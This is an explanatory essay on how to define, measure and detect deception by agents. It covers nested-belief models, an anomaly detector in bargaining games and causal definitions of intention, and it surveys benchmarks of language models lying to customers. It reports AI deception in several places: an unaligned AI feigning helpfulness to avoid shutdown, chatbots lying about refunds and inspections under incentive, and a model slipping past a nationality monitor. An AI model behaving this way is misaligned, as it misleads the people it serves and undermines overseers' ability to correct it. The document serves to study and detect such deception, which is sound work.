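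That last conclusion depends on how the listener is modelled. Top and colleagues have the listener in this example ignore what it cannot understand, but they also describe a listener that cuts off the part that is too deep. The buyer would then hear "I believe the car passed" as "the car passed" and be deceived. There is some evidence for the second rule, since children who fail at second-order reasoning tend to fall back on first-order reasoning instead of answering at random. Anyone who uses the logic to predict whether a lie will work should try both rules.

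The liar in the example also could not have planned the lie's effect. Agent $a$ reasons at depth 1, so it can only represent $b$ at depth 0, where $b$ has no opinion about what $a$ believes. To plan for $b$ to form a false belief about $a$'s beliefs, $a$ would need depth 2. The formal definition of a lie requires only that $a$ believes the opposite of what it says, but under the working definition a modeller would also want to know what $a$ expected to achieve.

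An agent may be unsure how deeply another agent reasons, and a remark can reveal that depth. In another example, $a$ does not know whether $b$ reasons at depth 0 or depth 1. When $b$ truthfully announces something about what $a$ considers possible, $a$ can rule out depth 0. Similarly, a buyer who says "you must think I'm in a hurry" shows that it is thinking about the seller's view of it, which gives the seller a reason to lie more carefully next time.

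### The arms race, and a way out of it

If every agent has a blind spot for agents that reason one level deeper, the natural defence is to add a level of reasoning. In 2023, Sarkadi built an evolutionary game on this idea, in which investigators need one more level than the deceivers they are trying to expose. Deceivers can respond by adding a level too, and then the investigators must add another.

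Modelling an opponent in more depth soon takes a lot of computation. The 2023 fruit-market paper estimates that a level $k$ agent that considers $M$ possible models of its opponent has to solve $M^k$ planning problems. With three models, that means 9 problems at level 2 and 27 at level 3, and each may be hard to solve. The same paper cites an estimate that people reason to a depth of about 1.6 levels on average.

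Alon and colleagues (2026) give the shallower agent a different defence. It stays at its own level but keeps checking whether any opponent on its list could plausibly have produced what it sees. If none could, it stops relying on its model. They call the framework ℵ-IPOMDP, after aleph, the Hebrew letter they use to label opponents missing from the agent's list.

This account of deception has four conditions. Deceiving must serve the deceiver at least as well as any other policy. For some period, the target must consider a false type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type. The false belief must lead the target to act against its own interest. Finally, the deceiver must reason more deeply than the target.

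The third condition excludes white lies and other deception that doesn't harm the target. The fourth is too strict as a general requirement, because two equally sophisticated poker players can bluff each other even when each knows the other might be bluffing. A deeper model of the opponent explains why the target cannot detect this particular kind of deceiver, but people also successfully deceive victims who are capable of understanding the lie.

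The paper also calls it deceptive when a level 0 receiver refuses offers so that a haggler will raise them. The haggler has no model of the receiver and stores only a range of offers worth trying. The paper puts the haggler's "mind" and "false beliefs" in quotation marks. Under the working definition, the receiver is better described as bargaining with a simple machine.

### How the detector works

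The defence has two parts, an anomaly detector and a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, the detector runs two checks on every type of sender the receiver can imagine:

1. It simulates 200 sequences of offers that this type might have made and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well and random ones badly. If the real offers compress much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails.
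2. It simulates how much the receiver should have earned from this type by now. If the actual total is unusually low or high, the type fails.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. The receiver carries on as usual until no types remain, then switches to the fallback, which in this game is to refuse every further offer. Refusing costs the receiver money too, but the threat works on a deeper opponent because such an opponent can simulate the receiver and predict the refusals.

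The first check catches a sender who claims to be random but offers 0.1 over and over. The second catches one who varies the offers but keeps them low. To pass both, a deceiver has to make offers that look random and give the receiver about as much as random offers would, which means giving up most of what it hoped to gain.

Without the detector, a level 1 sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected. At one illustrated setting, the detector cut the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. A sender content to keep only a tenth of the money adapted by making more varied and more generous offers. At the best settings, this doubled the receiver's average income from the 0.1 per round it gets when a sender exploits it.

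The results were worse against a sender that insisted on keeping half. This sender had little room to imitate a random one, so it usually set off the detector, and both sides then earned nothing. The receiver earned more than 0.1 per round only at the most lenient of the 25 combinations of settings. A smaller gap between the two sides' earnings therefore doesn't always mean the target is better off, because the gap also shrinks when the sender loses its income.

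The second game is zero-sum, and the agent that needs protection is itself a deceiver. One player chooses a row and the other a column, in one of two payoff tables. In the runs that matter here, only the row player knows which. These are the row player's winnings, which the column player pays:

| | Table 1: left | Middle | Right | Table 2: left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
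| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 is in play. A row player with no model of its opponent prefers the top row, which has an average payoff of 2, compared with two-thirds for the bottom row. A level 0 column player sees "top", infers that table 1 is in play, and plays the middle column, where it loses nothing. A level 1 row player therefore opens with "bottom". The column player then thinks table 2 is in play, plays left to be safe, and loses 4 a round.

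A level 2 column player recognises the bluff and plays right, so the bluffing row player loses 2 a round. The row player expects a level 0 opponent and attributes the odd choices to randomness. With the detector, it detects that no level 0 player would keep making these choices and switches to the row with the best worst case. In table 1 that is the top row, which an honest player would choose, so the defence stops one deception by making the first deceiver play honestly. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and from then on neither player gains anything from the other.

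### Where the detector fails

The detector's biggest weakness is false alarms. When the sender really was random, the receiver should have earned about 0.5 a round, but it earned only about 0.4 even with lenient settings. With strict settings, the detector almost always flagged the random sender eventually. False alarms are likely because each check, even at the most lenient setting, fails the most extreme fifth of the sequences that an honest sender would produce, and a type that fails once is ruled out permanently.

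The settings are also hard to choose in advance. A modeller can tune them on the types the agent knows, but the deceivers are by definition not among those types. The settings that worked best against the sender who wanted a tenth were not the best against the sender who wanted half or the random sender.

The detector can also miss a deception. A deceiver that imitates an innocent type well enough will pass both checks, and it can simulate the detector to find out how close to the limit it can go. If everyone behaves erratically, the range of normal behaviour becomes so wide that little stands out. An honest opponent can cause a false alarm by making a random mistake or by being unexpectedly generous, since the second check also reacts to earnings that are too high. False alarms can also occur because the agent started with the wrong idea of what honest opponents do.

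An alarm means that the opponent's behaviour matches no type on the agent's list. This is enough reason to stop trusting a prediction, but it does not establish an intention to deceive or a false belief. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the detector's yes-or-no output with degrees of fit, which would allow a milder response than refusing everything for ever.

### The least depth that each deception needs

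The logic of Top and colleagues counts changes of perspective, which gives a minimum depth for the model of the opponent in each kind of deception. This minimum applies to a deceiver that plans the effect on its target.

| Deception | What the deceiver has to think | Least depth |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a trick because it worked before | Nothing about the target's mind | 0 (not deception under the working definition) |
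| A lie about a fact, or a false trail | "The buyer will believe that the car passed" | 1 |
| A double bluff on someone who always believes the opposite | "The buyer will believe the reverse of what I say" | 1 |
| Hiding one's tastes, posing as another type of agent, or lying about one's own beliefs | "The seller will believe that I want the blue car" | 2 |
| A double bluff on someone who works out what the speaker is after | "The buyer thinks that I want it to believe the car passed" | 3 |
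| A ruse against someone who already expects the ruse of hiding one's tastes | "The seller thinks I am trying to make it believe that I want the blue car" and a plan around that | 4, the level 3 fruit buyer |

For the successful lies in the table, the target needs to reason one level below the deceiver. A target with fewer levels may not take in the message at all, like the listener at depth 0, and one with more may recognize the deception. A deceiver that doesn't know its target's depth should allow for several depths and give the lowest ones a fair share of the probability, or it will repeat the level 2 receiver's mistake with the haggler.

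Detail usually deserves attention before depth. Most lies about a car need only depth 1, and they fail when the seller is wrong about what the buyer knows, which rules it accepts or whether it trusts the seller. Adding levels does not correct these errors. To test whether an extra level is worth having, the modeller can add it and rerun the planner on the same cases. If the deceiver picks the same messages as before, the modeller can leave the level out.

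## How to apply the definition to learning agents whose minds cannot be read

A researcher can read Donald's log to learn why Donald said that the car had passed, but a trained neural network has no such log. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its choices earn a high reward, and none of the weights is labelled as a "belief" or an "intention". To decide whether a network has deceived another agent, the researcher has to ascribe beliefs and intentions to it based on what it does and what it would do in other circumstances.

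*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) proposes a behavioural definition of this kind. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game with chance variables for facts about the world, decision variables for the agents' choices, and utility variables for what each agent gains. Some arrows run from causes to effects, and others show what an agent can observe when it chooses. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives its choice for everything it might observe. Because the diagram shows what causes what, a researcher can change one variable and work out what else would change.

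### Belief and intention from behaviour

On their definition, an agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. For example, a buyer who buys the car believes that the car is safe if it would also have bought the car knowing it was safe, and would have walked away knowing it was unsafe. A scrap dealer who would buy the car either way has no belief about its safety.

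Philosophers use the word "acceptance" for acting on an assumption, which a person can do without believing it. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters between agents that have reasons to influence one another's behaviour.

An agent intends an effect if it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already been in place. This is the earlier test for aims and side effects, except that the researcher changes the game instead of the agent's prediction. A signaller S then deceives a target T about φ if:

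1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, later made the intention condition precise. Let π be the policy the agent followed, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, U its utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ held fixed}]$$

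and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. "Held fixed" means that the outcomes in Y stay as π would have made them, even though the agent now follows π̂. The researcher can also hold an outcome fixed in some random circumstances and not in others.

Using a set of outcomes solves the problem of the seller with two motives, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the buyer's false belief is worth 5 points to the seller, the employer's approval is worth another 5, and lying loses 2. Lying then scores 8. Silence would score 5 if only one of the two outcomes were guaranteed, but 10, more than lying, if both were, so the seller intended both.

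A researcher who does not know a network's utility cannot calculate either side of the inequality. With the behavioural version, the researcher only needs to check whether the agent changes its policy once the outcomes are fixed. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree, assuming that the agent chooses the best policy after any change to the game and abandons the alternative policy only for a strictly higher payoff.

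The behavioural version correctly excludes a system that only looks deceptive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* gives an example in which one coin flip determines whether a program trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program trades and hides it. But the coin flips would come out the same if the user's reaction were guaranteed, so the program did not intend that reaction.

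### A weak signaller and a possible attacker

The main example in the 2023 paper is the game described earlier between a possible attacker and a defender, here called the signaller. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The attacker sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats. The signaller gains 2 points if the attacker holds back and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

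| Signaller | Attacker holds back | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

The attacker gains 1 point if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise.

An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending but would earn 1 by retreating, because the attacker would then attack. Both types of signaller defend, so the attacker learns nothing about the type from seeing a defence. Holding back is right nine times in ten, so the attacker earns 0.9 on average by holding back and would earn 0.1 by attacking.

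The attacker holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, whereas it would attack if it had seen that the signaller was weak. So it believes that the signaller is strong, and in one game out of ten this belief is false.

We can check the signaller's intention by asking what it would do if the attacker were certain to hold back. A weak signaller could retreat and earn 3 instead of 2, so the signaller would switch to the honest policy of defending only when strong. Averaged over both types, bluffing earns 2.9, while the honest policy earns 2.8 against an attacker that responds to it and 3 against one that always holds back. The signaller therefore bluffs in order to prevent the attack. Under the 2024 version, it intends to prevent the attack only when it is weak, because a strong signaller would defend and escape attack under either policy.

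The last condition concerns the signaller's own belief. The signaller defends whether or not it is strong, so by the behavioural definition it does not believe that it is strong. All the conditions therefore hold, and a weak signaller that defends deceives the attacker.

The attacker thinks the signaller is 90 per cent likely to be strong both before and after it sees the defence, so the bluff doesn't make it any more confident. But if the weak signaller had retreated, the attacker would have learned that it was weak. In Chisholm and Feehan's terms, the signaller causes the attacker to keep a false belief.

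Two further cases show what the conditions exclude. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and misleads the submarine receiving it. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's course but did not intend the course that the noise produced. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate wrongly calls it in. The umpire intends the player to believe the call but also believes it.

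However, the conditions require the signaller to intend the target's decision and the target to have a false belief, but don't require any connection between the two. Suppose a buyer has read an outdated listing and thinks an unsafe car is safe. The seller knows it is unsafe, says nothing about safety and offers a discount to secure the sale. This meets the conditions, because the seller intends the purchase and the buyer's false belief affects it, even though the discount neither produced nor sustained that belief. Chisholm and Feehan's "but for" test would add the missing connection by requiring that the target hold the false belief under the signaller's actual policy but not under the alternative.

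### Running the test on trained agents

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Ismail Sahbane, Francis Rhys Ward and Henrik Åslund turned the 2023 definition into a program. The program checks every combination of values of the chance variables and flags a policy as deceptive if all the conditions hold in any one of them. They trained signallers by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for successful choices, and kept the target's policy fixed.

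One game is between the signaller and the attacker. In the other, the signaller knows a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to the target, who then has to guess the number. The signaller usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the target guesses the next number up. The target's best policy is still to trust every report, because it will be right at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with a third if it guesses at random.

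Without any safeguard, the signaller learned to deceive in both games. One safeguard removed the signaller's influence on the target during training. The signaller was then honest in the first game but learned nothing in the second, because influencing the target was its only way to earn a reward there. The other safeguard, called a shield, started from a policy known to be honest and accepted a better one only if the program did not flag it. It found the best honest policy in both games.

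These results show that a computer can apply the definition and that a designer can train against deception without forbidding all influence. They don't show that the program would catch deception in a large network, because both games last one step and are simple enough to solve by hand, and checking every combination becomes impractical as a game grows.

With a larger system, the researcher has to create a situation in which the outcome already holds and watch what the system does. Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin at the far end of a level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so collecting the coin did not fully explain its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end once a coin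 was in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

They also instructed the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. By the behavioural test, it intended to make the user say "banana" but did not intend to make them say "apple".

### Why nobody can deceive an agent about what it observes

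A year before the behavioural definition, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. They used multi-agent influence models, which are also diagrams of chance, decision and utility variables. In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's wishes, and the human can shut it down but cannot see which type it is. The AI gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 point for doing what suits its type and loses 1 otherwise. An unaligned AI therefore pretends to be helpful, which earns it 9 points, whereas showing its type would earn it −9.

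An agent S has an incentive to signal a fact to a target T if S has an incentive to influence T's decision but would have none if T could observe the fact. If T would also act differently after observing the fact, S has an incentive to deceive T. In the example, a human who could see the AI's type would shut down every unaligned AI, however helpfully it behaved, so an unaligned AI can influence the decision only because the human cannot see its type.

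Ward and colleagues prove that an agent S has no incentive to signal a fact that the target already observes whenever it makes a decision, and therefore no incentive to deceive the target about it. Letting the target observe a fact it already observes leaves the game unchanged, and S cannot both have and lack an incentive in the same game. Any influence S still has must work in another way, such as through a bribe.

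The theorem therefore follows from how Ward and colleagues define the incentive, and it applies only to what the target actually observes. A buyer who reads the inspection report observes what is written on it, not the state of the brakes, so the seller can still deceive the buyer about the brakes. If the seller can forge the report, the buyer observes only the forgery. The theorem also assumes that the target makes the best use of what it observes. For a designer, a brake sensor that the seller cannot tamper with is a better safeguard than any check on what the seller says.

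Another theorem in the paper shows that if the signaller can affect the target's payoff only through the target's decisions, the target does best when the signaller is truthful. In the shutdown example, the human gains 1 point for each right decision and loses 1 for each wrong one, so the human averages 1 with a truthful AI and 0 with one that always pretends.

Because this earlier definition ignores intention, it also covers side effects. For example, suppose an AI predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault and is rewarded only for precision. It reports coordinates too detailed for its human operator to understand, so the operator learns nothing. This AI has an incentive to deceive under the 2022 definition, but it is not deceiving under the 2023 definition, because it would report the same coordinates whatever the operator decided.

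### Measuring deception by the listener's regret

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, leave out the speaker's intention and measure what happens to the listener. A speaker is deceptive to the extent that the listener would have done better never to have met it:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[r_L(s,a_L^t)\mid b_L^0\right]-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[r_L(s,a_L^t)\mid b_L^t\right]$$

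Here $s$ is the true state of the world, $a_L^t$ is the listener's action at step $t$, and $r_L$ is its reward. The first sum is what the listener would earn by acting on its prior beliefs $b_L^0$, and the second is what it earns by acting on its beliefs after hearing the speaker, $b_L^t$. A positive score means that the speaker was deceptive, a negative one that it was "altruistic". (The paper prints the two sums the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation of the signs.)

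Suppose a safe car is worth 4 points to the buyer and an unsafe one is worth −6. The buyer initially thinks the car is 50 per cent likely to be safe. Buying would then earn −1 on average, so without the seller's message the buyer would decline and get 0. The seller says that the car passed, which raises the buyer's estimate to 80 per cent and the expected value of buying to 2 points. The buyer takes the car, which is unsafe, and loses 6. The regret is 0 − (−6) = 6.

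The reward can also be the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. If accuracy is the probability the buyer gives to the truth, it falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a belief regret of 0.3. Belief regret can differ from regret over the purchase. A buyer who was already 70 per cent sure the car was good would have bought it without the lie. If the lie raises its estimate to 90 per cent, the regret over the purchase is 0, but the belief regret is 0.2.

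To compare the scores with human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues had 50 people rate how deceptive a speaker was, from 1 to 5, in ten versions of each of three situations. They also asked three language models to rate the speaker. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Situation | Regret over outcomes | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
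|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the damage to the listener's beliefs more closely than the damage to its interests, which fits a definition based on false belief. The researchers fitted the combined measure to the ratings by regression and report no separate set of ratings to test it on, which gives it an advantage. Even with this advantage, it accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings for house sales and only about a seventh for nutrition advice.

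A follow-up paper, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), redefines "regret" as the average size of the change in the listener's beliefs after each remark, whichever way they move. The paper then shows why this is a bad measure, using an example in which a buyer wrongly assumes that a house has a garage and a basement, and an honest seller corrects both mistakes. The buyer's beliefs about five features change by 2, 3 and 1. The average is 2 on a scale that rarely goes above 2.5, so the honest seller looks highly deceptive.

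The replacement, belief misalignment, is the change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth. The buyer went from two mistakes to none over three remarks, so the score is −2/3. This measure is almost the same as the 2024 paper's belief regret, which already accounted for the direction of the change. In 60 dialogues, belief misalignment correlated with human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the flawed measure. With so few dialogues, such a small gap is weak evidence that belief misalignment is the better measure.

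A graded score is useful in training because a designer can subtract it from the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with a small language model selling houses. The resulting model's belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, but it also scored lower on the sales task (0.40 versus 0.53).

Regret gives a strange result for the weak signaller, which has kept the attacker from discovering a weakness. The attacker's regret is zero because it would have held back on its prior beliefs and still holds back after seeing the defence. Its belief regret is also zero because its estimate stays at 90 per cent. The formula compares the attacker with one that never met the signaller, rather than one that met an honest signaller.

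Alon and colleagues instead compare against a victim that reasons deeply enough to see through the bluff. Here that comparison would show no loss, because even an attacker that fully understood the signaller's policy could not tell a weak signaller from a strong one when both defend. The loss of 1 point would appear only in a comparison with an attacker that could see the signaller's type or that faced an honest signaller.

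### Whether the model of the target's mind still adds anything

The causal account keeps the requirements of intention and a target, and adds that the target must end up with a false belief. It does not require the deceiver to have a model of the target's mind. Ward and colleagues chose behavioural definitions partly to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have a theory of mind. Of the three requirements, the regret account keeps only the target.

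| Case | Working definition | Causal account | Regret account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak signaller defends | Deception if it models the attacker's mind | Deception | Neutral |
| A seller misreads a report, and the buyer buys an unsafe car | Not deception | Not deception | Deceptive |
| A seller lies, and the buyer ignores it | Deception, but unsuccessful | Not deception | Neutral |

The best argument for dropping the model of the target's mind as a separate requirement is that intention already implies it. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. An agent that intends to cause a false belief must therefore represent its act as causing that belief. The argument extends to networks whose models nobody can read. Jon Richens and Tom Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models*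 (2024) that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly, across a large enough range of changes to its environment, must have learned a causal model of that environment. If those changes include what the target can see, the agent must have learned how the target's choices depend on the target's information, which is at least a minimal model of the target's mind.

The best argument for keeping the requirement starts with an example from Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then goes out to play. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. On either explanation, it meets the conditions of the 2023 definition. It whines to get the owner to open the door, and wouldn't whine if the door were already open.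 The owner falsely believes that the dog needs the toilet, and the dog does not believe this. But if the dog has only learned that whining opens the door, it represents nothing about what the owner thinks.

This happens because the 2023 definition requires an intention about the target's decision, not about its belief, so a model that connects whining with opening doors is enough. Success at a simple task doesn't show that an agent has a richer model either. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that maximizes only the immediate result of each act can be optimal without having learned how its acts change the world. The signaller's game lasts one step, so a network could play it perfectly after learning only that defending is rewarded.

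Smith and colleagues call the trick conditioned deception. They reserve the term "tactical" for an act that an agent chooses because of its effect on another's mental state. To tell the two apart, they suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably repeating a trick.

A researcher can run a similar test on the signaller by letting the attacker see the signaller's type and letting the signaller find this out. Bluffing no longer works, so a weak signaller earns 1 by retreating and 0 by defending. A signaller that takes account of what the attacker knows will retreat, while one that has only learned to defend will keep defending. The signaller must learn of the change through a cue that is new to it, because if it met informed attackers in training, it may have learned to retreat from them without taking account of what they know.

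Requiring a model of the target's mind is therefore redundant for an agent that intends a false belief and adapts to changes in what its target knows. The requirement still adds something to the 2023 conditions, which a well-trained dog can meet. It is also worth keeping for a practical reason, because an engineer can probably stop a trick by removing its trigger, whereas an agent that models its target may find another way to mislead the target, or may mislead the engineer.

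Engineers often can't tell which kind of agent they face in a real system. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications from certain nationalities more critically. This behaviour got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. They expect it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle it.

### How the verdict depends on the researcher's model

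All these ascriptions depend on the causal graph and on the alternatives the researcher considers. For the weak signaller, the alternative was to defend only when strong. Suppose the researcher had instead considered always retreating as the only alternative. Even if the attacker were certain to hold back, that policy would earn 2.1 on average, less than the 2.9 from bluffing. By the formula, the signaller would then have no intention to prevent an attack, although its behaviour would be the same.

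The graph may also differ from the agent's own picture of the situation. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions in French for making the explosive C-4 and asked it to translate them, which it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. The researchers meant this sentence to fix only one outcome, whether the user knew how to make C-4. But it may also have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. So the refusal doesn't show that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, even though it stopped once the user already knew how.

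The behavioural test can also fail when lying carries no penalty. If the signaller no longer gets an extra point for the action that suits its type, and the attacker is certain to hold back, a weak signaller earns 2 whether it defends or retreats. It has no reason to change its policy, so the test may find no intention, even though the signaller was bluffing for the same reason as before. The proof that the two versions of intention agree avoids this problem by assuming that the agent returns to the alternative policy whenever the two policies are equally good. A network trained only for reward need not do that, and many lies carry no penalty. For example, saying "it passed" is no harder than saying "it failed". A researcher can break the tie by attaching a small penalty to the misleading message and letting the agent adapt.

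Under this definition, an agent has no beliefs about anything that makes no difference to its actions. A strong signaller that can see it is strong does not count as believing it, because it would defend either way. An attacker under orders to attack everyone has no beliefs about the signaller's strength, so nobody can deceive it about that, even if it would give a confident wrong answer when asked. The definition also reduces degrees of confidence to yes or no. The attacker holds back whenever it thinks a strong signaller more likely than a weak one, so it counts as believing the signaller is strong whether its confidence is 51 or 99 per cent. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions at all.

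A researcher can reveal some hidden beliefs by adding a decision that depends on them. For example, the attacker under orders could also bet on whether the signaller is strong, and varying the odds would show how confident it is. The bet has to be small enough not to give either side a new reason to mislead the other. The signaller should not know about the bet, because caring about it would change the signaller's incentives.

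## How to judge whether a language model has deceived

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can look like Donald's log, but it is weaker evidence. A planner's log records the steps that led to the act, while a model's written reasoning is more text from the same network that writes the answer, and the model may act on something it never wrote down. However, an evaluator can run the same conversation again with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a human suspect.

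Suppose a dealership's chatbot has a record that a car failed inspection but tells a buyer that it passed. For each of the three requirements, the evaluator has a question to ask and something to change.

| Requirement | Question | What the evaluator changes | Result that points to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Does the false statement follow the incentive? | Whether the dealership gains from a sale | The chatbot says "it passed" only when a sale pays |
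| Target | Does the statement depend on whether it could mislead this listener? | What the buyer already knows or can check | The chatbot tells the truth to a buyer who holds the report |
| Model of the target's mind | Does the message fit what the listener believes? | What the chatbot learns about the buyer's beliefs | The chatbot finds a different message for a buyer who knows that the inspection skips the brakes |

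The questions about the target and about its mind overlap, because a chatbot gets information about its buyers only through text. But the chatbot could use a crude rule for a buyer who has the report, such as never contradicting a document the buyer has seen. A rule that simple wouldn't lead it to mention the inspection to one buyer and the new brake pads to another. The evaluator can also change what the buyer knows without telling the chatbot. The chatbot's message should then stay the same, and if it changes, something else in the conversation is affecting the message.

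An evaluator who cannot rerun anything needs many conversations with the same chatbot, in which the incentives and the customers' knowledge happen to vary.

### Checking what the model knew

A language model that gives a false answer may just be guessing. Guessing is a fault, but it differs from deception because the model has no true belief to hide and isn't trying to mislead anyone about the answer.

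A model that is guessing can respond to incentives without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of answering a test question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, it loses 0.6 points on average. The model may therefore guess only when wrong answers carry no penalty, so an evaluator has to check what the model knows before varying the incentive.

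A guess can also deceive about something other than its subject, as when the financial consultant who knew nothing about stocks misled his client about his own expertise. A model that registers its own uncertainty but invents a source to look well informed may be doing the same.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) builds the knowledge check into a benchmark called KnownLieBench. The tested model acts as a customer-service agent with a written policy and a customer's record. Before the customer appears, it answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original card. Only the cases it gets right count towards its deception rate. GLM-5.2 got about 11 per cent of the entitled customers' cases wrong at this stage. It had no customer to mislead and nothing to gain, so those answers were errors rather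 than lies.

The check covers only that one fact. An agent that invents a fee or a deadline may not be contradicting anything it knows. In about a third of the conversations where the agent lied under an incentive alone, it mentioned at some point the option the customer was entitled to. Counting only the other two-thirds as deception lowers the average deception rate from 21.9 to 14.7 per cent.

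Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Yakov Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, their answers ranged over all ten, although every run had been identical until he asked, so the models had no earlier choice to report. When he wrote a choice into the prompt, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A model's confession that it "knew all along" may likewise be made up when it is asked, so the evaluator should rely on facts that were in the model's context when it made the original statement.

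Chance can also produce a false statement. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may output a false answer even when it assigned the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov asked the models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. When the sampling rules allowed the false answer, about one response in five was false, and in some of these cases the true answer had the higher probability. An evaluator should therefore repeat each run many times or, if the model's probabilities are accessible, read them directly.

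### Varying the incentive

After the knowledge check, KnownLieBench puts the agent in a conversation with a simulated customer under one of three conditions. In the control, the agent has no reason to deny the refund. In the incentive condition, its private instructions give the company's reasons for wanting a denial but never mention lying. In the instructed condition, they direct it to deny the entitlement and make up an explanation. The benchmark has 112 cases, in 64 of which the customer is entitled to the remedy, and covers eighteen models. Here are four of them, with the percentage of conversations in which the agent lied:

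| Model | Control | Incentive only | Instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 9–16 | 86–88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 52–54 | 86–87 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash readily lies when instructed to but rarely when it only has an incentive, so a test that only orders models to lie would overstate how often it deceives. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the incentive raises the rate of lying by about 50 percentage points. Differences of one or two points mean little, because GPT-5.1, another model, labels the lies, and human reviewers rejected about 9 per cent of its lie verdicts in a sample.

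DeepSeek's result is good evidence that its false statements serve the company's interest. But the agent learns what its employer wants from the same prompt that supplies the incentive, so it may be obeying what it takes for an order. Reversing the incentive would help. If the company profited from approving refunds that customers weren't entitled to, an agent pursuing profit should start to lie in the customers' favour.

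The incentive also doesn't establish whether the agent lied in order to change what the customer believed. An agent can refuse a refund by closing the case, whatever the customer thinks. Its false explanation might be meant to get the customer to accept the refusal, or it might just be the sort of text that usually accompanies one.

Results from other benchmarks differ on which incentives matter most. *DecepEval* (2026) tests agents on tool-use tasks. The prospect of a gain produced the highest deception rate of any condition in eight of its nine models, and pressure produced the lowest in seven. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, pressure raised the rate of active deception, as the benchmark defines it, from 50 to 68 per cent, while a reward raised it only to 56. An evaluator who tries only one incentive and sees no change has therefore not shown that the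 model is honest.

The rate of passive deception in the same benchmark was 64 per cent without an added incentive, 63 per cent with a reward and 65 per cent under pressure. The models often produced misleading output, but the rate barely changed with incentives, so these results aren't evidence that the models intended to mislead. They may still have intended to, because the task itself may already reward a model for appearing to have finished.

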